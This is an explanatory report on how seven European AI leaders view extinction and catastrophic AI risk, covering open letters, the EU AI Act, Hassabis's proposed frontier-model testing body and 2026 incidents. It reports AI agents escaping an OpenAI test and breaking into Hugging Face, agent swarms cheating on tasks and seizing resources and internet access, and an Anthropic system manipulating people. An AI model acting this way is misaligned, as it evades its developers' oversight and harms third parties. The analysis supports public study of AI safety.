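# What European AI company leaders have said about existential and catastrophic AI risk

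## Who are the seven leaders, and which public warnings did they sign?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI will cause humanity to die out or permanently lose control of its future. Researchers had argued about it for years before it became an ordinary question for company executives in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Since then, leaders of AI companies have discussed it in interviews, before parliaments and in open letters. Among them are seven who lead or have led companies with European roots: Arthur Mensch, Jonas Andrulis, Torsten Reil, Clément Delangue, Emad Mostaque, Demis Hassabis and Connor Leahy. Their positions range from calling extinction warnings a diversion to demanding a ban on the most powerful systems.

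### Terms

A catastrophic risk is less severe than an existential one. It is the risk of very large-scale harm, such as mass deaths or the failure of vital infrastructure, that humanity would survive. If someone used a chatbot to help design a virus that killed ten million people, that would be a catastrophe, but humanity would recover. An executive can worry about that and still think extinction is fantasy, so it matters which kind of risk a speaker means.

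Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human abilities across all or nearly all mental tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human abilities across nearly all of them, though campaigners define it differently. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, defines it as systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". *Superintelligent AI*, by the campaign group ControlAI, defines it as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. A system could plausibly have the skill to meet the first definition but lack the money, machines or access needed for the power described in the second.

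Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. Most people who fear extinction from AI expect it to happen this way. P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. Some speakers count only the death of everyone, others also count permanent subjugation, and many give no deadline, so two people's numbers are usually not comparable.

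An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. The developer cannot take it back after release. Mistral AI, Stability AI and Hugging Face built businesses around such models, so a rule against publishing them would directly hurt all three.

### The people and their companies

Arthur Mensch, a former DeepMind researcher, co-founded Mistral AI in Paris in 2023 and is its chief executive. Mistral trains language models, releases many of them with open weights, and sells access, support and a chat assistant to businesses and governments. It is the most clearly European company in this group, with French founders and a French headquarters, though American funds own some of its shares.

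Jonas Andrulis founded Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, Germany, in 2019 and stepped down as chief executive in October 2025. Reto Spörri and Ilhan Scheer took over the management. When it announced the change, Aleph Alpha said Andrulis would become chairman of the board. He did not take up that post, according to Heise's *Schwarz Group secures more power at Aleph Alpha*, but kept 28% of the shares, more than any other owner. In February 2026 he launched a new company, CNTR, with money from the consultancy Roland Berger. It makes AI agents for industry that can stop and ask a human a clarifying question, according to Tech.eu's *Aleph Alpha’s former CEO lures Apple engineer from US* (2026). He therefore made his statements before October 2025 as head of Aleph Alpha and now speaks as the founder of a much smaller firm.

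Aleph Alpha now develops small language models for companies and government agencies and helps them use the models. On 16 September 2026 it signed a merger agreement with Cohere, a Canadian model developer (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*). If regulators approve the merger, the combined company will trade as Cohere, have headquarters in Berlin and Toronto, and keep a research centre in Heidelberg.

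Torsten Reil worked in computer games before he moved into defence, co-founding Helsing in Munich in 2021. He runs the company as co-chief executive with Gundbert Scherf. Helsing makes drones and military software, and its investors valued it at $18 billion in July 2026, according to the German aviation report *Investoren pumpen 1,8 Milliarden US-Dollar in Helsing* (2026). Stan (2026) wrote in *Helsing lands Germany's €580M combat-cloud contract* that in June 2026 the German government was preparing to pay Helsing €580 million for "combat cloud" software left over from a failed European fighter project.

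Clément Delangue is co-founder and chief executive of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The company's European connection is mainly its founders, three Frenchmen who started it in New York in 2016. It is still headquartered in the United States, with a sizeable team in Paris.

Emad Mostaque founded Stability AI in London. The company became famous in 2022 for Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator. He resigned as chief executive in March 2024 and later founded another AI company, Intelligent Internet.

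Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. It is still based in London, but it belongs to Google's American parent company, Alphabet, and develops Google's Gemini models. Hassabis, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, was its chief executive until 5 August 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that he then became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the development of Gemini. Hassabis told staff in the announcement that he believes AGI is close. His new job covers AGI strategy and scientific uses of AI, so he still influences the company's direction but has less direct control over its products.

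Connor Leahy, who is German-American, helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that built some of the first freely available large language models, in 2020. In 2022 he co-founded Conjecture with Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour. The EA Forum describes it as a for-profit company in London working on alignment, meaning research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. He led it until 2026 and announced in March of that year that the project was winding down. Modern CTO's podcast episode *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy* introduces him as US Director at ControlAI, his current position, which makes him the only one of the seven whose job is now campaigning.

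### Three public texts

The first of the three is the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Physicist Max Tegmark and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn were among the Institute's founders, as Fortune (2023) noted. The signatories called on all AI labs to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not do so quickly.

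The signatories wanted labs and independent experts to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". They also wanted dedicated regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, legal liability for harm caused by AI and public money for safety research. The request was narrower than many people thought. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published days later, the organisers explained that they did not want to halt AI research in general or products already on the market.

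Little of the letter is about extinction. Its rhetorical questions cover propaganda and lost jobs before machines that might replace humans and the loss of "control of our civilization". Someone worried mainly about disinformation could have signed it in good conscience.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, says in 22 words that preventing human extinction by AI should be a global priority, alongside other large dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center, a US non-profit, kept the statement short on purpose. It thought experts found it hard to voice their most serious concerns, and it wanted to show how many shared them. The statement does not call for a pause, a law or a deadline, which is probably why Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic could sign it while their companies trained ever larger models.

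The superintelligence statement, which Bloomberg Government covered in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Unlike the pause, this ban has no end date, and the statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree or how anyone would measure public support. The ban would not apply to ordinary AI products. In its press release, the Future of Life Institute argued that AI tools could help people flourish, and aimed its criticism at companies that build dangerous technology without oversight or broad public consent.

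### Who signed

Hassabis, Mostaque and Leahy signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which lists Hassabis and Mostaque with the titles they held in 2023. News coverage of the March 2023 pause letter named Mostaque and Leahy among its signatories.

| | Pause letter (March 2023) | Extinction statement (May 2023) | Superintelligence statement (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur Mensch | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
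| Jonas Andrulis | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Torsten Reil | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Clément Delangue | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Emad Mostaque | Signed | Signed | Unconfirmed |
| Demis Hassabis | Unconfirmed | Signed | Unconfirmed |
| Connor Leahy | Signed | Signed | Unconfirmed |

"Unconfirmed" means the person may or may not have signed. The extinction statement has hundreds of names and the other two have tens of thousands, and the Future of Life Institute's pages show totals first. On the superintelligence statement's site, the Institute reports 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition, but on its page for the pause letter it reports 134,015 for the same statement. The two figures may date from different months.

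The last column is the least informative. Even Leahy's entry adds little, because he now works for an organisation that wants superintelligence banned, which makes his view clear whether or not he is on the list.

A missing signature does not prove disagreement. Some people don't sign because nobody asked them, because their employer would object, or because they dislike one clause. Others find the text too mild. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning of extinction, wrote in *Time* in March 2023 that he had not signed the pause letter because it asked for too little. A signature is better evidence, but only of agreement with the text signed. Hassabis's signature on the extinction statement shows that he took the risk seriously in 2023, but not whether he wanted labs to stop.

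### July to September 2026

Many of the leaders' latest remarks respond to events in the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, Delangue's company. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running programs and using the internet.) In August, METR, an independent evaluator, published an investigation of the break-in.

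Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking one year since the book of that name, that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May. They say that OpenAI disclosed this only at the end of July, and incompletely, and that the August findings were much worse than its first announcements had implied. They also mention a similar incident in which an Anthropic system manipulated people. They repeat the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of successive secret AI "civilizations", in which swarms of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and to get resources and internet access. The three are campaigners, and "civilizations" is Patel's interpretation of what the agents did, but the basic facts are serious without it. The agents acted against their developer's wishes, though people could still stop them, so this was not a full loss of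 control.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow AI development, and Hassabis responded publicly. Amodei's call went further than the extinction statement he had signed.

In the same months OpenAI decided not to release one of its own models, GPT-6.1 Astra.

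## Which leaders doubt or pass over extinction risk, and what worries them instead?

Of the seven leaders, Arthur Mensch argues most openly against extinction warnings. He has called extreme risks science fiction and accused the companies that talk about them of having something to sell or to hide. Clément Delangue distrusts those companies' warnings too, though he talks more about who controls AI than about whether it could kill everyone. Jonas Andrulis and Torsten Reil are better known for their views on European dependence and defence.

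### What Mensch has said

In late September 2023 Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, and users soon found that it would explain in detail how to make a bomb, which rival chatbots refused to do. Mensch said at a conference in early October that leaving out moderation "was not a mistake", according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). He described Mistral's models as "middleware", a tool for developers much like a programming language, which people can also use to write malware. He argued that whoever builds an application should make it safe, and that the model's maker should supply the tools for doing so.

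That works well enough for a bank that puts a chatbot on its website, since the bank wants a filter and customers can complain if it fails. It works badly when someone downloads an open-weight model to do harm, because the application maker is then the attacker. A model can also contain bomb-making instructions, which a programming language doesn't. This may not matter much for bombs, since the recipes are already online, but it would matter a great deal for a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus.

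In April 2024 Mensch told the *New York Times*, "The whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God," and added that as a strong atheist he didn't believe in AGI. Hogg (2024), in *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI*, noted that Mensch also wanted light regulation in Europe, which might explain some of his scepticism. His remark about God isn't much of an argument, because whether a machine can match people at nearly all mental tasks is an empirical question. He still expected AI to be capable enough that workers would need retraining in about two years, not ten.

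Mensch made his fullest attack on extinction warnings at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He told delegates on 19 February that the danger was "too much concentration of power", with three or four huge companies owning AI and access to information, according to European Business Magazine's *What Happened at the AI Summit in Delhi?*. Sam Altman of OpenAI had suggested at the summit that the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI, because superintelligence could arrive within a couple of years. In January, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had published a long essay on the risks of advanced AI, including its use to create biological weapons.

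The next day *Le Monde* and the radio station France Inter asked him about Altman's and Amodei's warnings. According to *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*, he answered, "These are mostly distraction tactics." He called scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity "still science fiction". The real risk in the near future, he said, was massive influence on how people think and vote, and the people talking about extreme risks owned the tools for it. He had already described assistants such as ChatGPT and Grok as potential "thought control instruments".

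On 12 May 2026 Mensch testified under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence. A deputy asked whether Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking skills, was as powerful as people said. Mensch replied that one American competitor was very good at the "marketing of fear" (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). He said that AI models' hacking skills had been rising steadily and predictably at every lab at once for six months, and that Mistral's own models could find all the vulnerabilities Mythos was said to have found.

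If Mensch was right, Anthropic had less reason to present Mythos as unique. That would also be more worrying for the rest of the world, because a skill is harder to contain when many labs' models have it. But his claim covered only finding flaws that others had already made public. According to Nolan (2026), in *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*, tests showed that Mythos could exploit flaws as well as find them, and run whole attacks by itself.

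He also told the deputies that Mistral designs its systems so that people take the important decisions, but that people are a little lazy and think less the more a machine does for them. About ten designers at Mistral work on keeping users alert. But he argued that a company had no democratic standing to set limits for the armed forces, and that autonomous systems were indispensable for deterrence because Russia already used AI heavily in its drones. As with Mistral 7B, Mensch left responsibility for the use of the technology to the customer. "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business," he said two weeks later in AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026). RTÉ's *Mistral CEO rejects Pope Leo's AI criticism* covered his reply to the Pope, who had just criticised military AI.

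His criticism of rivals shifted over the summer. Franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026) reports that in June he said OpenAI and Anthropic wanted regulation to stop competitors catching up. On 29 September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, he told CNBC that the American safety debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". Constantin (2026), in *'A cover for the negligence'*, reports that he also said companies need systems that can contain AI agents, since agents with many tools "can go and do things that you do not expect". Mistral gives its business customers software to monitor their agents. It has no plans to slow development of its most advanced models.

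On 8 October, two days after Mistral launched its model Large 4, Arthur Mensch returned to France Inter and again played down apocalyptic risks, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). He said Mistral was only a few months from catching the American companies and praised the new model's ability to run for "hours and hours".

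Ifri, a French institute for international relations, also brought Mensch together with Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and former Google researcher who has long warned that AI will outsmart people. Ifri's undated announcement, *AI and Systemic Risks*, lists vulnerable infrastructure, the balance of power between nations and weak governance as topics for discussion, but does not record where the two men disagreed.

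### Does his argument hold?

Across his statements, Mensch claims that the extinction scenarios are unfounded, that the people who voice them benefit from doing so, and that other harms are closer and deserve the attention instead. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

He has offered the least support for the claim that the scenarios are unfounded. "Still science fiction" is partly a statement about timing and leaves open what will be true in five years. It also groups very different scenarios together. Amodei's essay discussed biological weapons, and a terrorist who used AI to make one could cause a catastrophe without superintelligence or loss of control.

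Mensch's own remarks about agents weaken the claim further. If agents do unexpected things and need containing, then whether AI could ever escape human control depends on whether containment keeps working as agents become more capable. People were eventually able to stop the agents that got loose in the summer of 2026, but in his reported answers to CNBC and in New Delhi, Mensch gave no reason to expect that this will last. The people who fear extinction haven't proved that containment will fail, and a break-in at a website is very far from the death of everyone. But Mensch sells software to manage this problem, so "science fiction" is too strong a phrase for it.

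Warnings may benefit the companies that voice them. A company whose model sounds dangerously powerful may find it easier to attract customers and investors, and large companies can afford rules that would put a small one out of business. Others share Mensch's suspicion. Constantin reported that David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, told technology companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic", and that a senior Pentagon official warned of a "coordinated campaign" of fearmongering.

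Some evidence suggests that the warnings are not just marketing. OpenAI gave up sales when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, although it may have gained some reputation for caution. According to *L'appel d'un ingénieur pour ralentir le développement de l'IA* (Saillofest, 2026), one of Anthropic's leading engineers put the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next few years above 10% and asked for a slowdown. Telling customers that a product may kill them would be a strange way to sell it, and a slowdown would cost his employer money. Hinton had already left Google when Mensch was describing AGI as a religion, and he had no model to sell.

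Mensch also has a commercial interest in the matter, so if such an interest discredits other speakers, it discredits him too. If governments dismiss the warnings, Mistral can keep publishing open-weight models without new restrictions, and distrust of American labs brings it customers. In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models. The Next Web reported that Mistral's incoming marketing chief thanked "Anthropic and the US government" for showing why Mistral was in such an interesting position. *« On s'est retrouvés sous les projecteurs »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) describes how Mensch used the extra attention that month to announce a new open-weight model.

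A company's motives for warning about a risk can't settle whether the risk is real. A company that makes smoke alarms gains from talk about fires, but fires are still dangerous. Mensch's accusation of negligence also weakens the rest of his case, because a company can only be negligent about something dangerous. The agents he had in mind were a much smaller danger than extinction, but they were the kind of danger that safety researchers had been warning about.

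His claim about nearer harms has the best evidence. He told the deputies in May that relying on foreign AI for defence would be irreversible, and that Europe would become a "vassal state" if it did not build its own industry. He said it would be too late in two years. Events a month later proved part of his point. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) describes how users outside the United States lost access to the two models without warning, after a US government directive that cited national security. Nolan says the Mythos cut-off lasted two weeks. A cut-off like that could already harm a hospital or an army that relied on such a model.

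He has also long been concerned about power. He told the inquiry that he and his co-founders started Mistral because their time at the big American companies had convinced them that an oligopoly was forming. He compares AI to electricity, a resource a country must be able to produce for itself, and he expects Europe to spend the equivalent of a tenth of its wage bill on it within three or four years. If that money goes to American companies while jobs disappear and electricity prices rise, he thinks the result could be "explosive". "AI is really about power," he told Nolan. His fear about elections has less evidence behind it so far, since he described what AI assistants could do to voters but didn't cite an election they had swung.

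Still, a nearer harm isn't necessarily more important. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and 1% is a tenth of the Anthropic engineer's lower bound. Losing access to a model for two weeks would do far less harm. Mensch can justify putting dependence or propaganda first only if the probability of extinction is very close to zero, or if he can show that nobody can do anything useful about it. So his ranking depends on the "science fiction" claim, which he has defended least. Governments can also work on more than one problem, and some measures, such as outside testing of powerful models, would help with several.

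### Delangue and concentrated power

Delangue has made a similar argument about power since 2023, but without Mensch's scorn. In written testimony to the US House science committee that June, he argued that open research and open-source AI help universities, civil society and policymakers counterbalance big private companies, and make it harder for those companies to hide how their systems work.

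Later in 2023, TIME put to Delangue the opposing argument that advanced AI, if dangerous, is easier to control when fewer companies have it. Delangue answered that the biggest risk is "to have power and understanding concentrated in the hands of a few". He said that companies may mean well but exist to make a profit, that regulators can't regulate what they don't understand, and that spreading the technology creates "counterpowers". He did not want everything published for everyone, and pointed out that Hugging Face lets developers share a model with researchers only.

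The interviewer worried that openness also puts powerful AI in the hands of people who would abuse it, and Delangue's answer only partly addresses this. Regulators do need to see inside models, but a law could give them access without giving it to everyone. Counterpowers help where defenders gain as much from a tool as attackers do. That may be true of software, where a model that finds flaws can help people fix them as well as exploit them. It is probably less true of biology, where making and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than releasing a virus. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so a release that turned out to favor attackers could not be undone.

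By 2026 he had also become ruder about warnings from the frontier companies, which train the most powerful models. In Bloomberg Technology's *Hugging Face CEO Weighs In on Anthropic AI Model's 'Dangerous' Label* (2026), broadcast on 29 June, he accused them of years of "doom marketing". His example was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI first held back as too dangerous to release. The example is fair, since OpenAI published the full model in November 2019, nine months after announcing it, and no disaster followed. But one false alarm about a weak model is little evidence about much stronger ones.

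Unlike Mensch, who concluded that governments should ignore the companies, he said in the same Bloomberg Technology interview that it was fair for Washington to press them for more openness about their models' abilities, since outsiders can't easily test a model they can reach only through a company's servers. He wanted startups, universities and open-source developers exempted from the same rules because, he said, they lack the lawyers, their models are easy to examine, and the most dangerous abilities are in the frontier labs.

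That last reason may not hold for long if his later forecast is right. Five weeks later he said that Chinese developers clearly dominated open models, and that he wouldn't be surprised if they dominated at the frontier too by the end of 2026 or in 2027. If open models become the strongest, they can no longer be exempted for being weaker, though he could still argue that outsiders can inspect them.

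He made that prediction on 3 August, in an interview that Quartz reported, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents had attacked his company. He wasn't alarmed by the attack, which he blamed on engineering mistakes, and he called the relationship with OpenAI a "healthy collaboration". He said that Hugging Face had used Nvidia's version of a Chinese open model to deal with the attack, which supports his view that defenders need open models. He also predicted a huge market for AI cybersecurity in which "probably open models will be kings", which would be very good for Hugging Face. Engineering mistakes can explain how the agents got out of their test environment, but not why they then attacked another company, which is what worries people who study loss of control.

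### Andrulis and Reil

Andrulis built Aleph Alpha on the promise that European governments and companies could use AI without depending on American suppliers. But in September 2024 he told Bloomberg that just having a European language model was not a sufficient business model. He was talking about business, so the remark doesn't show what he thinks about extinction risk.

Reil publicly makes the case for Helsing by arguing that democracies must have their own military AI or face enemies who have it. Helsing has said that a human operator of its HX-2 attack drone stays involved in all critical decisions. That promise concerns control over individual weapons, so it is not evidence that Reil considers extinction from AI either likely or absurd.

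### The EU AI Act

Mensch has opposed parts of the EU's AI Act for years. In late 2023, when the French and German governments resisted binding rules for the large models that other products run on, press reports linked their position to lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, supported stricter technology regulation in office but later lobbied against tougher provisions in the Act, according to Nolan. France's transparency authority found no problem with his move. In July 2025, Mensch and other European chief executives asked for a two-year delay to the Act's main obligations, arguing that EU rules were unclear and overlapping.

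His main reason is that rules favour large companies. He told the inquiry in May 2026 that Mistral employs five people just for compliance, which it can afford, but that someone starting a company would be scared off and leave for the United States. American companies also have far more lobbyists in Brussels to shape the rules. This is a reasonable complaint about paperwork in general, but it applies less to the parts of the Act that deal with extreme risk, because the strictest duties for general-purpose models start at a level of computing power that almost no new company could afford.

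Hugging Face was less critical of the Act than Mistral. In July 2023 it joined GitHub and other organisations in asking for clearer exemptions for open-source developers, but did not oppose the Act as a whole. Reil had less reason to get involved, since the Act does not cover systems made purely for military use.

Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025. Its safety chapter requires the makers of the most powerful models to assess a short list of severe risks, including loss of control.

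## Why does Demis Hassabis keep building AI that he says could be catastrophic?

Demis Hassabis takes the risk of extinction more seriously than Mensch does, and he signed the 2023 statement that called reducing it a global priority. He has also spent his career building AI. At Davos in January 2026 he called the technical dangers "a very tractable problem if we have the time and space", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. Six months later he wrote that the AI field and society were not giving themselves that time.

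### What he thinks could go wrong

Hassabis worries about people who use AI to do harm. At a summit in San Francisco on 4 December 2025, he gave cyberattacks on energy and water systems as an example of a catastrophic outcome. "That's probably almost already happening now," he said, though perhaps not yet with very sophisticated AI (Axios, *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks*, 2025). By July 2026 he had added biological and nuclear threats. He said open models could have such capabilities within 18 months, beyond any government's control (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). He also expected risks from the big labs' own closed models.

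He also worries about the AI itself. At a summit in India in February 2026, he said that more independent systems would be more useful but might do "things that maybe we didn't intend when we designed them" (Deccan Chronicle's *Google DeepMind CEO Warns of AI Risks, Calls for Global Cooperation*). A company can't easily remove this danger without losing the independence its customers pay for. The danger would grow if AI began to improve itself without human help. In May he said that all the leading labs were working towards this and that it carried risks. So far he saw only "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make human engineers faster (Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, 2026).

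At the December summit, Hassabis described his p(doom) as "non-zero" and refused to be more exact, calling precise percentages "nonsense because no one knows", according to TeamDay's summary of the interview, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*. If the risk is above zero, he said, "you must put significant resources and attention on that".

Hassabis has a point in declining to give a percentage, since there are no earlier superintelligences to base one on. But a "non-zero" risk could be one in a million or one in three, and a reasonable person might keep building at the first figure and stop at the second. His decision to continue must depend on some rough estimate of the risk, even if he won't put a number on it.

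His language about timing became more urgent during 2026. In December 2025 he thought AGI was five to ten years away and would probably need one or two more big breakthroughs. In January he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and called Elon Musk's talk of a singularity "very premature", according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026). (The singularity is a hypothetical point when AI improves itself faster than people can understand or control.) In May he told Google's developer conference that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". He admitted to Axios that he had chosen provocative words to make governments and economists hurry.

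His forecast changed much less than his language. In May he still expected AGI around 2030 and thought it possible by 2029, about a year before the earliest date in the range he gave in December.

### Why he builds it anyway

Hassabis told Fortune that he started DeepMind "with the mission of solving intelligence" and then using it "to solve everything else". His best evidence that AI can do this is AlphaFold, which his drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs, builds on. In a podcast that Versolexis transcribed, he said he hoped next for better batteries and a room-temperature superconductor, and that DeepMind was also working on fusion.

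He set out his larger hope in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay he published on 14 July 2026. He wrote that AGI might have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, and that resources might eventually stop limiting human progress. If he is right, delaying AGI would mean that people die of diseases it could have helped to cure.

AlphaFold is strong evidence that AI can speed up science, but weaker evidence that science needs AGI. It does one job and can't run a cyberattack or copy itself to another company's servers. A government could restrict general systems while leaving tools like AlphaFold alone. Hassabis said at Davos that the industry was doing too little work of this kind. He would probably answer that a narrow tool can't choose which problem to work on. In January he said that finding the right question is often much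 harder than finding the answer, and that current AI couldn't find the right question.

Hassabis doesn't think companies should settle all of this alone. He has said that ideally the world's best scientists would take the last steps to AGI together, with philosophers, social scientists and economists helping to decide what people want from it. When Bloomberg asked him in January why anyone should trust Google, he pointed to its scientific culture and to its board, which has a Turing Award winner as chair and a Nobel laureate as a member. That guarantees little, because distinguished scientists on a board still answer to shareholders and Google is in what he called "ferociously competitive" conditions.

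### The institutions he proposes

His oldest proposal is a CERN for AI, modeled on the physics laboratory near Geneva that many governments jointly fund. In October 2023 he told the *Guardian* that he would start with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reports on the state of the science, followed by a CERN for safety research and perhaps one day an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency to audit AI systems. He has also repeatedly asked for minimum safety standards that apply across borders. "But it has to be international," he said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), because otherwise nations would compete.

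In July 2026 he made a more practical proposal, and it starts in one country. Hassabis wants the United States to set up a standards body like FINRA, the private, industry-funded organisation that polices American brokerages under government supervision. Its board would include independent experts and open-source representatives. It would work like this:

1. The body picks a set of benchmarks. Any model that scores above the thresholds counts as a frontier model, wherever it comes from and whether it is open or closed. Weaker models, such as those from startups and universities, are exempt.
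2. Developers voluntarily hand over frontier models up to 30 days before release. The body tests them for hacking and biological skills, signs of deception and attempts to get around safeguards.
3. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model must pass them before anyone can deploy it in the US market.
4. If the situation becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

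Hassabis told Axios he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year and that talks with the Trump administration had been "very positive". Amodei preferred a government agency like the aviation regulator, with the power to block unsafe models. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reported growing support for Hassabis's proposal but questioned whether it was a good idea.

One weakness is that developers would help write the tests for their own models. Hassabis anticipated this, and wants the body to build its own secret tests once it has the expertise. Foreign companies are a harder problem. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* found it unclear why they would submit to American approval, and noted that China wanted a global organisation open to every country. Access to the US market is a real incentive for companies that sell there, but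 a poor one for a developer who publishes an open-weight model from abroad, since Americans can download it regardless. The plan is therefore weakest against one of the dangers Hassabis described to Axios, open models that no government can control.

### Would he slow down?

At Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause, so that regulation and society could catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing. "I think so," he replied, in a passage reproduced in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). He added that a pause by one company, one nation or the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on some minimum standards. He also said that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment".

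Safety campaigners applauded the promise. The journalist Robert Wright objected, correctly, that it was easy to make, since nobody expected the other companies to agree any time soon. It was also vague, because Hassabis did not distinguish between agreeing on minimum standards and agreeing to stop, which is far harder.

At the same meeting, Hassabis discussed the pace of AI development with Dario Amodei, who expected AI to overtake people sooner than Hassabis did. Hassabis said "a slightly slower pace" might be good, so that society could get this right, but that it would take coordination. Amodei said he would prefer Hassabis's longer timeline. Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor of *The Economist*, told Amodei he could just slow down. Amodei answered that rivals abroad were building the same technology at a similar speed and that an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. He said that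 if the United States stopped selling them chips, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and that he was confident the two could work that out.

By July, Hassabis was proposing a slowdown "among the Frontier Labs", which would need the agreement of perhaps a dozen companies rather than the whole world. He wrote that it would happen "if deemed necessary", but did not specify who would decide or on what evidence.

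When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Hassabis posted that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct" (Hindustan Times, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). The post supports Amodei's aim but leaves Hassabis free to reject any particular limit. A few days later, his company opened the DeepMind Institute to study what follows AGI, including safety and how to share the gains (Constantin, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, 2026).

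On 14 October he told a summit in Dublin that the year's hacks by AI agents were "early warning shots". He said the systems weren't yet powerful enough to do major damage, but the same weaknesses would matter more as the systems improved (The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026)). He thought "serious incidents" could come within one or two years unless companies and governments tightened security (ABC Color's *Agentes de IA podrían causar “incidentes graves” en uno o dos años* (2026)). He had called Anthropic's Mythos a warning shot in May and AI-driven hacking a set of warning shots in July.

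The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026) reported Hassabis's suggestion that AI developers learn from nuclear safety, and his view that regulation had to be balanced against opportunity. Liu's *谷歌首席科学家警告* (2026) reported that he also asked for an international standards body. The break-in at Hugging Face began in OpenAI's own testing, and the July plan might not have prevented it because outside review would start at most 30 days before a release. Hassabis did list strong internal cybersecurity among the practices he wanted leading labs to adopt, but he proposed only to encourage it.

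### Is he racing towards the thing he fears?

Former employees of Hassabis gave some of the bluntest warnings of autumn 2026. In CNA's *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (2026), a former Google DeepMind researcher warned on 14 September that AI could "kill all humans" and that time to prevent it could be running out. On 23 October, former Google DeepMind research scientist Alex Turner told a summit organised by the Indian broadcaster NDTV that the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years was one in three. He called this an intuitive judgement, not a model's output, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity*. He wanted the leading companies to slow their largest training runs while smaller labs and businesses carried on.

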